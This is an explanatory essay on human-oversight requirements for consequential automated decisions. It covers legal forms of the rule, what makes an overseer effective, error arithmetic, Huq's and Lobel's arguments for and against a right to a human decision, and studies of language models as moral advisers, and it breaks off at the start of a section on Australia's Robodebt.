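# Should AI systems be barred from consequential decisions without qualified human oversight?

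## What a human-oversight requirement is

A human-oversight requirement is a rule that forbids an organisation from letting software make certain decisions about people unless a person has some control over the result. The rules cover consequential decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the loss of a job or a benefit, a medical treatment, a grade or a prison term. They are common. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some version. The versions differ considerably, and people often use the same words for quite different arrangements.

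Suppose a bank refuses someone a housing loan. A loan officer may have read the file and decided alone, or she may have also considered a score from an AI model. Or the model may have sent the refusal by itself while an employee monitored its decisions and could stop or change any of them. If nobody monitored the model, the refusal was a solely automated decision, one with no meaningful human involvement.

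The officer who decides with the score in front of her is *in the loop*, because no decision takes effect until she has acted on it. The employee at the screen is *on the loop*, because the system acts by itself while he monitors it and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The letters stop if the officer goes home, but they keep going out if the employee does. The two roles can look alike on a screen. A bank officer who must click "approve" before a letter leaves is in the loop, but if the letter leaves automatically unless she objects within ten minutes, she is on the loop.

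The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) draw the line differently. In *Humans in the Loop*, they count as in the loop any individual "involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", which could include the employee at the screen when he stops one refusal. Monitoring also varies in timing, and Baum and Laux distinguish watching in real time from periodic review and from setting limits in advance. A weekly audit of refusals may improve next week's decisions, but it comes too late for this week's applicant unless the bank holds the letters until the audit is over.

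Neither position guarantees that the person thinks about the case. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a medical example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In an experiment published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy dropped significantly where the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere, and that a long run without bad consequences can teach people to be careless.

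Rubber-stamping is approving a system's outputs without examining them. An officer who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day is still in the loop, because no letter goes out without her click, but she isn't overseeing the system. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared monitor on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in it. The EDPS describes something close to rubber-stamping in Durham, England, where police officers began using a program called HART in 2017 to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. The officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program. For such cases, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the decision is automated and build their safeguards accordingly.

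### Three forms of the rule

*The right to human decision* distinguishes between a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to have a human decide instead of a machine, and a ban on machines making particular kinds of decision.

Under a right of review, the bank may let software refuse the loan on its own. A person reviews the refusal only if the applicant objects, so she has to learn that software was involved, suspect a mistake and find the time to complain. Even then, a person may not be involved. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes what could happen when someone contests an automated decision under European law. A person might make a new decision and ignore the algorithm. But if the right to contest is separable from the right to human intervention, the bank could respond with a second fully automated decision.

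A ban on machine-only decisions doesn't help an applicant whose loan officer rubber-stamped the score, because the bank has complied on paper with the rule that a human must decide. Her only remedy is human review. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of written submissions on AI decision-making, quotes the Australian academics Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, who want a right to such review even where a human made the final decision. In its submission, National Australia Bank instead asked for the same accountability for AI and human decisions. The applicant would then have whatever appeal she already has against a loan officer's decision, and no special right.

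An opt-out lets the applicant ask for a person before the model decides. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for vetting AI projects, includes a version for people who feel that dealing with the system puts their dignity at risk. A project team that does not know whether such people will be able to turn to a human must find out before it continues. Still, an opt-out protects only those who use it, and the EDPS notes that people do not always know that an automated system is deciding about them.

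A ban applies without anyone having to invoke it, so the bank breaks the rule when the model refuses a loan on its own, even if the applicant never finds out. The strictest bans reserve a whole task for people. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, a survey of American legislation, describes an Illinois bill naming nursing tasks that AI may not perform, including assessments, care plans and triage. Barring AI from consequential decisions *without qualified human oversight* is milder, because the bank may use the model if a suitable person controls the outcome. It is still stronger than review or an opt-out, because the bank must provide that oversight in every case, whether or not the applicant acts.

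Anyone drafting a human-oversight requirement has to choose whether a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, or only monitor the system and be able to stop it (a human "on the loop"). If monitoring is enough, a bank can comply even though nobody will have looked at the files of most applicants it refuses.

### What makes an overseer qualified

Some laws require human oversight without specifying the reviewer's qualifications. A 2025 Virginia law, in Khan's account, requires only "human involvement" in critical criminal-justice decisions made with AI, which nearly any employee could supply. Other laws require a professional licence. A law Washington State passed in 2026 requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. A licensed physician knows medicine but may not know how this particular program goes wrong, which takes training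 on the system itself. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later.

An overseer also needs the authority to overrule the system. A California bill on critical infrastructure would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. Khan reports that an earlier draft also prohibited system designs and performance targets that might push workers into accepting the model's recommendation. The dropped clause was probably more useful, because a loan officer may be allowed to reverse a refusal but be afraid to do so. The EDPS observes that operators fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. A qualified overseer is someone with the competence, information, time and authority to judge the system's output and change the decision.

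Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists, have worked out the most exact version of this idea. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and ask what a person would need in order to avert one. Their answer is that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power.* She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an employer who ignores her objections as a matter of routine.
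- *Epistemic access.* She has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would follow. The knowledge need not be perfect. It may have to include social facts, for instance that a seasonal worker's income arrives in four months of the year.
- *Self-control.* She can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can the job. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.
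- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and marks down highly ranked applicants of colour may have power, knowledge and self-control, and the oversight still fails.

Ordinary conflicts of interest can also undermine an overseer's good intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must keep a hiring system fair but also invite only the best-looking candidates. Employers cannot entirely prevent such problems through design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' work. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but argues that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

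Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They treat it as something that makes a person more likely to meet the conditions, and someone without it will probably not meet them. A legally required licence is therefore a good sign of effective oversight, but an employer can still undermine that oversight with a bad interface or a quota of forty files an hour.

The group defines moral responsibility as the first three conditions together, and effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An overseer who could not have changed the outcome is therefore not morally responsible for it, whatever her job description, though her employer may still blame her. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than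 those who had one. The experiment measured what participants felt, not how many crashes they prevented, but it suggests that an employer who takes away an overseer's power may also weaken her grasp of the situation.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep the terms "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different things. They also leave open how much effectiveness is enough. The EDPS instead calls oversight effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. An inspector can check the four conditions before the system makes any decisions, but judging outcomes requires measuring two rates. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the overseer corrects, and the wrongful override rate is the share of its correct decisions that the overseer changes to wrong ones.

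Judging whether an overseer reduces errors requires both her catch rate and her wrongful override rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model refuses 1,000 loan applicants, 100 of them wrongly. An overseer with a catch rate of 60 per cent reverses 60 of the wrongful refusals. If her wrongful override rate is 5 per cent, she also reverses 45 of the 900 correct refusals, and total errors fall from 100 to 85. If it is 10 per cent, she reverses 90, and total errors rise to 130. In general, where *e* is the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate, oversight reduces errors only if *ce* > *w*(1 − *e*). The more accurate the system, the lower the wrongful override rate must be for a given catch rate. If one refusal in 100 is wrong and the catch rate is still 60 per cent, the overseer adds more errors than she removes once she reverses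 more than about 0.6 per cent of the correct refusals. This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, though a legislator might reasonably think a wrongful refusal worse than an unwise loan.

### Weizenbaum and the first laws

The case for keeping some decisions from computers is older than these measurements. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the simple conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s and became one of the sharpest critics of his own field. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes him complaining in 1972 that no human any longer answers for "what the machine says", which leaves people no basis on which to challenge it. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but argued that they "ought not be given such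 tasks". He thought they might get some cases right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His argument rested on a distinction between deciding and choosing. Just Tech's page on the book explains that deciding is computation, which a programmer can ultimately write down, while choosing comes from judgment and can take in emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Better accuracy would not have met his objection, and a human signature on the computer's decision probably would not have either.

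Less than two years later, France passed its data protection law of January 1978. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) records the final text, which contained two bans. The stricter one barred courts from basing any decision that involved an appraisal of human behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. The other barred administrative bodies and private parties from using such processing as the *sole* basis for decisions of the same kind. A bank could therefore consult a personality profile before refusing a loan, but a judge could not consult one before passing sentence. Article 3 also gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were used against them.

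The same law set up institutional oversight, which controls whether and how an organisation uses a system, rather than reviewing single decisions. Under Article 15, public bodies generally needed a reasoned opinion from a new seventeen-member commission before they could start automated processing of personal data. The government could override an unfavourable opinion only with the assent of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Private organisations mostly had only to file a declaration. In April 2018, *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) restated both the stricter and the weaker ban for the revised law, with the stricter one still applying to the courts.

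The European Community adopted the milder ban in Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive of 1995. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, calls it a "qualified right" not to be subject to certain automated decisions, where "qualified" refers to the right's exceptions, not to anyone's competence. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, studies the role of dignity in this line of law. The European Commission also had a practical concern. In a passage quoted by FIDIS, a European research network on identity, it warned that a machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate his own responsibilities. This warning about automation bias predates most of the current literature on AI. Yet Article 15 applied only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an official who deferred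 to the machine could exempt a decision from the rule by signing it. FIDIS looked for court cases on Article 15 and found none. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 replaced Article 15 with Article 22, which on its face gives stronger protection, according to *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*. Article 14 of the AI Act of 2024 directly addresses the effectiveness of oversight.

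## Whether people have a right to a human decision

Laws that restrict automated decisions seldom state what is wrong with such decisions. If a bank uses a model to refuse a loan to someone who would have defaulted, it isn't obvious what she has lost by never dealing with a person. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, found no answer that holds in general. He wrote about decisions by the state, mainly in welfare and criminal justice, that rely on machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from past cases.

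Huq first asks what a right to a human decision could mean. Every machine decision already has some human element, because people choose the data a system learns from and the outcome it predicts. If that were enough, every agency would already satisfy the right. Huq concludes that the right has to concern timing, requiring a person to exercise judgment *after* the system has classified the individual. American courts have moved a little way in this direction. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a computed risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision.

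Huq then tests four justifications for the right: that people decide more accurately than machines, that the individual has an interest in taking part in the decision and giving her own reasons, that the state owes her a reasoned and individual judgment, and that machine decisions harm society.

### Accuracy

One of his examples seems to favour human review. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing help because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

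Huq answers that accuracy should be judged across a whole system, not in one case. American constitutional law requires a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low, but it does not guarantee a correct decision, even in a criminal trial. He argues that by this standard machines often do better than people at tasks both can perform. He cites a study of domestic violence arraignments, which estimated that using a model's forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20 to 10 per cent, though he acknowledges that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict an individual's violence. He also cites Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective program for locating defective water pipes. The city abandoned it in 2018 under pressure from residents, and the people who then chose where to look found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

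A system's errors may also fall more heavily on one race than another. Huq takes this seriously but treats it as a separate problem. There are several ways to measure false positives, and equalising one measure between groups almost inevitably makes another unequal. Human judges face the same difficulty, and they may make more errors and distribute them just as unfairly.

None of this fully answers Taylor's case, because her rescuer checked the machine's result rather than replacing the machine. Huq must therefore also claim that adding a human check tends to make a good system worse. He cites two studies in which probation officers overrode a statistical assessment of offenders and made the predictions less accurate overall. His more famous example is the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple paper algorithm that bound American judges until the Supreme Court made it advisory in 2005. Differences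 between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some districts, and several studies found that racial disparities grew too.

The probation studies support Huq better than the sentencing guidelines do, because an officer's prediction of reoffending can be checked against what happens and a sentence can't. When two judges sentence similar burglars differently, the difference doesn't show which of them erred. Huq concedes in a footnote that calling a disparity unwarranted requires some idea of why we punish.

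### When review adds errors

Huq does not put his claim about review into a formula, but a hypothetical calculation shows when it holds. With the same symbols as before (*e* for the machine's error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *w* for the wrongful override rate), the errors that remain after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones she introduced:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Imagine a reviewer who catches half of the machine's mistakes and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of its correct decisions.

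| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.4% |
| 10% | 7.7% |
| 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 1% | about 3.5% |

This reviewer reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than about 5.7 per cent of the time. Below that rate, she introduces more errors than she corrects. The calculation holds her two rates fixed, which probably overstates her usefulness, since people pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right. It also assumes that there are only two possible outcomes and that one is known to be correct.

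Huq considers a narrower right, under which only people the system has refused may ask for a human to review the decision. An agency could narrow it further by admitting appeals only from those who fell just short of the threshold. He still expects this right to do harm, because he doubts that the people who appeal will be those with a good case. Money, education and social class may predict who appeals, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell an honest applicant from a scheming one.

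The same arithmetic shows how much depends on this guess. If 1 per cent of refusals are wrong, appeals to the reviewer in the table reduce the number of errors only if wrongly refused people are about six times as likely to appeal as rightly refused ones. If 10 per cent are wrong, wrongly refused people need to be only a little more than half as likely to appeal. A ratio of six is conceivable, since someone whose file contains another person's criminal record has more reason to complain than someone who knows that she earns too much to qualify. But the actual ratio is an empirical matter, and Huq offers no measurements of it.

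If the machine is accurate, the objection from error is stronger against a bar on machine decisions without oversight than against a right to appeal. Under the bar, the reviewer sees every case, including the great majority that nobody would have contested, and could replace any correct decision with a wrong one.

Counting errors also leaves out how bad each one is. Huq is right that reversing a correct decision can do harm. A released defendant may commit a violent crime, and paying a benefit to the wrong person may leave a needier person without it. He also points out that a society which convicts on proof beyond reasonable doubt, rather than certainty, accepts some wrongful convictions. But that standard also counts against his argument, because it reflects the courts' view that convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one. An agency that thought a wrongful refusal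 more than six times as bad as a wrongful grant would want the reviewer in the table even for a machine with a 1 per cent error rate.

### Taking part and giving reasons

Some people want a human decision even if it will be no more accurate, because they want to take part in it. Huq finds that existing law recognizes this interest less than one might expect. American defendants may represent themselves at trial, but only within strict formalities, and most use their right to counsel and let a lawyer speak for them.

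Huq also disputes that a human decision respects a person's dignity more. A claimant in a crowded welfare office has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may rank her in a few minutes or simply dislike her. Software at least does not judge her in that way. She may also understand an official no better than a program. Huq thinks a defendant without legal training finds the criminal courts about as baffling as an algorithm. If all she wants is an explanation, another program might provide it. He suspects that what remains of the demand for a human decision is "little more than an aesthetic preference" that our children may not share.

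This usefully corrects the idea that every encounter with an official is dignified, but Huq offers it as a plausible assumption and has no figures on how claimants feel. Their feelings surely differ. One claimant may be relieved to fill in a form at home, while another may feel that nobody has listened to her. If so, dignity supports letting people choose, as an opt-out does, but does not clearly support a rule that imposes either a person or a machine on everyone.

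Taking part can also change the result, because the applicant may know something that the system does not take into account. Huq replies that the law often fixes the relevant facts in advance. If the speed limit is 50 miles an hour, a driver's reasons for doing 70 don't matter, but they could under a rule to "drive reasonably." Many benefits have similarly fixed criteria, so a person reviewing an automated refusal of one would have nothing to add.

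But that does not answer Taylor, who wanted the agency to correct a fact that everyone agreed was relevant, not to consider a new and unexpected one. A fixed rule applied to a wrong record gives the wrong answer. Huq replies that the agency owes people in her position a better system, not a second opinion from an unreliable human. He worries that correcting mistakes one at a time will delay the repair of whatever causes them. But agencies also learn about bad records from complaints, and he allows that individual review may help diagnose wider faults.

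### Reasoned and individual judgment

The third justification concerns how the state behaves, whatever the result. One version holds that the state must have reasons for what it does to people. Huq observes that it often gives none, for example when police officers stop people in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that a machine decision does have reasons, which people supplied when they decided what the system should predict and from what data. Because those reasons are fixed in code, officials may find it harder to change them afterwards to suit the result.

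The other version holds that the state must judge each person as an individual instead of by the statistics of a group. Huq sees some merit in this, and explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes on that basis that the screen is blue. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because she sees it. If the screen turned out to be another colour, the owner's mistake would need no special explanation, but the friend's would suggest a problem with her eyesight, because only her belief depended on what the screen actually showed.

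The difference between individual evidence and group statistics matters when a court decides what someone did. Punishing people because most people like them are guilty cannot deter them, since the punishment does not depend on their conduct. Huq thinks this point is too narrow to support a general right to a human decision, because the state mostly uses machine learning to predict, not to establish past facts. Engineers can also give a machine individual evidence, and people rely on group statistics too. He adds that deterrence is the state's interest, not the individual's.

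That last step seems hasty. A person whom the state punishes based on averages could not have avoided the punishment by behaving well, which gives her a reason of her own to object. But she would be objecting to the kind of evidence used, and she could object equally to a human judge who used the same averages.

Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a more demanding idea of individual justice. On this view, a decision-maker must assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and only human judgment can meaningfully do this. This seems to rule out any model that learns from past borrowers, because it has no other basis for assessing a new applicant. More data would let the model sort applicants into smaller groups, but it would still be generalising from earlier cases.

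Binns's position can hold even if people generalise, as long as they can set a generalisation aside. Huq remarks that even good judgment often rests on sound generalisations, and a loan officer who has seen many seasonal workers default will remember them when the next one comes in. But she may also see that this applicant differs from the others in a way nobody had thought to record, and decide that the difference matters, though she may not have time to do so.

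An officer who judges each applicant on his own merits may treat two similar applicants differently. Someone who values consistency will object, as Huq does about sentencing. The argument for individual justice is most persuasive where the law asks for a judgment of a whole person or family, as in sentencing or a child custody dispute. It is much weaker when an agency compares an income with a limit.

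### Effects on society

It can be an advantage that human decisions are slow and expensive, because the state will probably stop, fine or monitor people more if machines make it cheap. Huq lists other possible effects. Organisations with a great deal of data may gain power over everyone else. Officials may trust software too much, though in 2020 he saw no strong evidence of this for machine learning. The mammography experiment of 2023 has since provided some. The law might also stop developing, because an engineer has to specify a system's goal completely before it can learn, whereas a judge can work out what a vague rule means as new cases arise.

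Huq accepts that such effects could justify keeping human decision-makers in particular places. But he denies that they justify an individual right, since a right does nothing until someone exercises it, and scattered individuals are in a poor position to restrain a government or a large company. This argument is much weaker against a bar, which applies whether or not anyone complains and slows down every decision, not just the contested ones. A legislator who mainly fears cheap and limitless state action could accept nearly everything Huq says about rights and still vote for a bar.

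### A well-calibrated machine, and an exception

Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*, which people could enforce in court. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a model calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often outcomes occur. For example, about 30 per cent of the people it gives a 30 per cent chance of default should default. For Huq, the system must at a minimum avoid relying on flawed training data and meet the common standards of its industry. It should also satisfy the requirements of due process, privacy and equality, which he leaves for later work to spell out.

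The proposal focuses on the fault that may have harmed thousands of people, not just the one who complained. It also makes complaining harder. Taylor could show an official that the record was wrong, but to show that a background-check system was badly calibrated, she would need its data, its results for other people and probably an expert. Without regulators or auditors who can do this for her, the right would do little for her. An industry's common standards may also be low.

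Huq considers machines unsuitable where there is too little data, or where nobody can measure what the system is meant to predict. Critics say that nobody can measure a propensity to violence or a teacher's contribution to her pupils' learning. More importantly, Huq would keep machines out of decisions with an ethical or otherwise normative element, and he sees no prospect of their being fit to make them "any time in the foreseeable future". He adds that many questions courts now decide have such an element.

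This exception is larger than it looks. Huq counts bail and sentencing among the plausible uses of machine learning, because both involve predicting what a defendant will do. But a forecast that someone has a 30 per cent chance of reoffending does not settle whether that is high enough to keep him in jail. Somebody has to make the ethical judgment of how to weigh his liberty against the safety of others. Welfare decisions can also involve more than facts. Whether a claimant's income is below the limit is a factual question, but deciding whether she had a "good reason" for missing an appointment may require an ethical judgment. Even the designer who chooses which measure of false positives to equalise is making a moral choice, though he makes it once for everybody.

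One way to keep the exception small is to have the machine forecast risk and a person decide how much risk is acceptable, either case by case or by setting a threshold beforehand. With a preset threshold, nobody considers the individual defendant. Deciding case by case is close to the human oversight that Huq set out to question, and it depends on the person not simply adopting the machine's score.

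A reviewer's catch rate and wrongful override rate also cannot be calculated for moral decisions, because an override can be counted as a correction or a new mistake only when the right answer is known. A bank can often find out later whether a borrower repaid a loan, but no later event reveals whether a five-year sentence should have been four. The finding that overrides make predictions worse therefore does not show whether they make moral decisions better or worse.

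### Judges who could be defendants

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer a reason for human decisions that does not depend on accuracy. They hold that it matters whether a person who judges others is open to the same kind of judgment, which they call *role-reversibility*. They say, partly in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be tried by a jury herself, and she decides with the thought that she might have been the defendant. They connect role-reversibility with self-government, because it means that people who are subject to the law also apply it.

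In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez describe the argument as a reason to keep some human judgment even if machines become demonstrably better in every utilitarian sense. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that a humane legal system needs mercy, which nobody could automate even in principle.

Huq had already considered mercy and thought it a poor basis for a right, because it is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. That doesn't follow. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, but it makes sense to say he should be able to ask someone who can grant one. Similarly, a defendant might have no claim to leniency and still have a claim to a judge capable of it. Huq also notes that officials can sometimes show mercy after a machine has decided. This is a better objection, because a machine could then determine guilt or risk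 as long as a person could soften the consequences.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi questions whether role-reversibility matters in itself. He regards it as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. When people do the judging, those ends may require judges who could themselves be judged under the rules they apply. A society with AI judges might achieve the same ends by other means, making role-reversibility unnecessary. One such end might be to protect people against judges who treat others more harshly than themselves. An AI judge would have no self-interest to protect, so people would need other safeguards against harshness, perhaps public control over its rules. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez have to reply that being judged by an equal is valuable even when it brings no further benefit, and people's intuitions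 about this differ.

Human institutions don't always meet the ideal of role-reversibility either. Jurors come from the public and return to it, but an immigration judge who is a citizen cannot be deported, and a prosperous official who refuses someone a housing benefit will probably never apply for one. In such cases the reversal is partly imaginary. The ideal supports human decisions most clearly where the decision-maker could change places with the person being judged. It doesn't support review by someone who merely passes on a score without judging the person.

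### Apparent and actual human involvement

A human name at the bottom of a letter can hide the fact that a machine made the decision. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes between whether a person is in the loop and whether one *appears* to be. In what the paper calls *skeuomorphic humanity*, a person seems to be deciding but a machine has full control. (A skeuomorph is a design feature kept for its familiar look, such as a picture of a button on a screen.) In *faux automation*, the decision looks automatic but people are making it out of sight.

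One example is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who looks like someone who could help but will not depart from her script, however unreasonable the result. An applicant explains his case to her and gets nowhere, because she has no power to change anything. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues compare her to a bait-and-switch because her presence calms the applicant but offers him no real appeal. He might have been better off with an obvious machine, because he would have known to complain elsewhere.

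Faux automation, in which people do work that appears to be done by software, misdirects complaints. Social network users who believe that software removed their posts blame the software, although human moderators may have removed them. People can also mistake software for a human and a human for software within the same service. Google introduced Duplex as software that telephoned restaurants in a convincing human voice, but later told the *New York Times* that a person had started about 25 per cent of the calls and had stepped in during about 15 per cent of those that began automatically.

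Besides misleading individuals, such arrangements make it harder for the public to decide whether it wants a task automated, since it cannot see whether the task already is. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues allow that some illusions could be for the best, such as a care robot whose human manner comforts an elderly patient. But a right to a human decision would have to protect more than the *feeling* of dealing with a person, which Huq suspects is all people want. A sufficiently lifelike chatbot could provide that feeling, yet most people who ask to speak to a human about a refused benefit want someone who can change the decision, and would feel cheated to learn that they had got a chatbot.

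### A right to a machine decision

In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that the law should recognise a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, wherever it outperforms people. In some circumstances, she would have the law prohibit human intervention altogether. She finds it odd that legislators are keenest to require human involvement when the stakes are highest, since mistakes do the most harm in those cases.

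Lobel complains that critics list a machine's failures without asking how often people fail. She would compare the two on how well they perform now, how many people they can serve, how opaque they are, how easily one can trace their failures, how much they are likely to improve, and who would be liable. She also thinks people are irrationally attached to human decision-makers, and mentions experiments in which patients were willing to accept worse care to have one.

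Much of Lobel's evidence comes from transport. In 2023 the California legislature passed a bill to require a human safety driver in self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed it. Lobel agrees with the veto, because a driver who took over at the wrong moment could make the truck less safe. She cites an American government figure that human error causes 94 per cent of serious crashes. Even if that figure is right, it shows only how many crashes a perfect driver could prevent. A real machine would prevent some of them and cause others, so the comparison she asks for needs the machine's own crash record.

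Her other examples support something weaker than a prohibition. Airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet between them vertically if they are on autopilot, but the pilots remain on the loop because they stay in the cockpit and can take the controls. Lobel also cites research by Amit Haim, who found that algorithmic tools helped caseworkers to investigate child abuse and lowered the risk of invasive investigations. That finding favours giving caseworkers a tool rather than removing them.

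The argument for excluding people is nevertheless sound when a machine is very accurate, its errors come to light, and tests show that human overrides do more harm than good. In such cases, requiring that someone be able to override the machine will hurt people. Some medical diagnoses and some driving may already meet these conditions, but they are demanding. Criminal sentencing doesn't meet them, because there is no agreed outcome against which to test a sentence.

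Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, reaches a similar conclusion. His *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, responds to Huq's article and largely endorses it. He accepts that machines may be unable to make fundamental value choices, but otherwise favors whichever method produces better decisions, and he wants governments to design, test and audit their systems to that standard. With Lobel, he has argued that American agencies have a constitutional duty to automate where doing so better serves public goals.

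Coglianese doubts that the public's preference for human decision-makers will last. He cites eBay's automated system for disputes between buyers and sellers, which apparently works so well that customers who have used it are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute, though they may simply be keener customers. Claimants who now wait years for an official to hear their case might prefer an immediate decision from a machine. He expects that calls for a right to a human decision may eventually give way, in some areas, to calls for a right to a machine decision. On this view, both rights depend on performance, and either would lapse once the other method did better. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would object that he omits the reason for human decisions that does not depend on performance.

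### Language models as moral judges

When Huq wrote his exception, hardly anyone thought software could produce a respectable moral argument. Psychologists have since tested how people rate the moral reasoning of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) showed a representative sample of 299 American adults pairs of short moral evaluations, one written by a person and the other by the model GPT-4. Participants didn't know this when they rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked them to pick out the computer's answers, they did better than chance, perhaps partly because those answers were better written.

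Undergraduates wrote the human texts in that study, so the comparison was not very demanding. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared a later model, GPT-4o, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, using 50 dilemmas from his *New York Times* advice column, "The Ethicist". About 900 Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

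People seem to react differently when they know that an adviser is a machine. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies in which participants trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser. This may be prejudice, as Lobel would probably say, or sensible caution about an adviser whose next answer is hard to predict.

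The ratings weaken one part of Huq's exception. He thought machines unfit for ethical decisions because of what they could not do, and people now often prefer what machines write to what a philosopher writes. But the ratings measure approval, and a fluent, considerate text may score well while reaching a bad moral conclusion. The participants also judged a few paragraphs about a problem that someone had already described. None of these studies tested whether machines can find out what happened, decide which parts of it matter, and do so consistently over hundreds of cases, as a judge or a caseworker has to.

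Even a perfect score would not settle whether the model has the authority to decide. A law professor may write better opinions than a judge, but she cannot send anyone to prison, because nobody has appointed her and no one could appeal against her sentence. This authority comes from an office, with rules about who may hold it and who must answer for its use. These questions are especially pressing with weapons. Weizenbaum had made a similar distinction between what computers can do and what people ought to let them do. Someone who writes to an advice column can ignore the reply, but a defendant has to serve her sentence, so she can reasonably ask for more than the assurance that other people approved of the reasoning.

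## Welfare systems that decided without caseworkers

On Huq's view, welfare decisions that only compare an income with a limit should be among the easier ones to automate. In the 2010s, Australia automated the recovery of overpaid benefits, and Michigan automated the detection of unemployment fraud. Both governments took caseworkers out of most decisions and later had to return money to people they had wrongly pursued.

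### How Robodebt invented debts

Australia calculates income support each fortnight, and recipients who work must report their earnings for that fortnight. Employers separately report yearly pay to the tax office. Until 2015, if the two records did not match, a compliance officer at the Department of Human Services would contact the recipient, examine the file and, if necessary, use legal powers to get information from the employer. Officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year.

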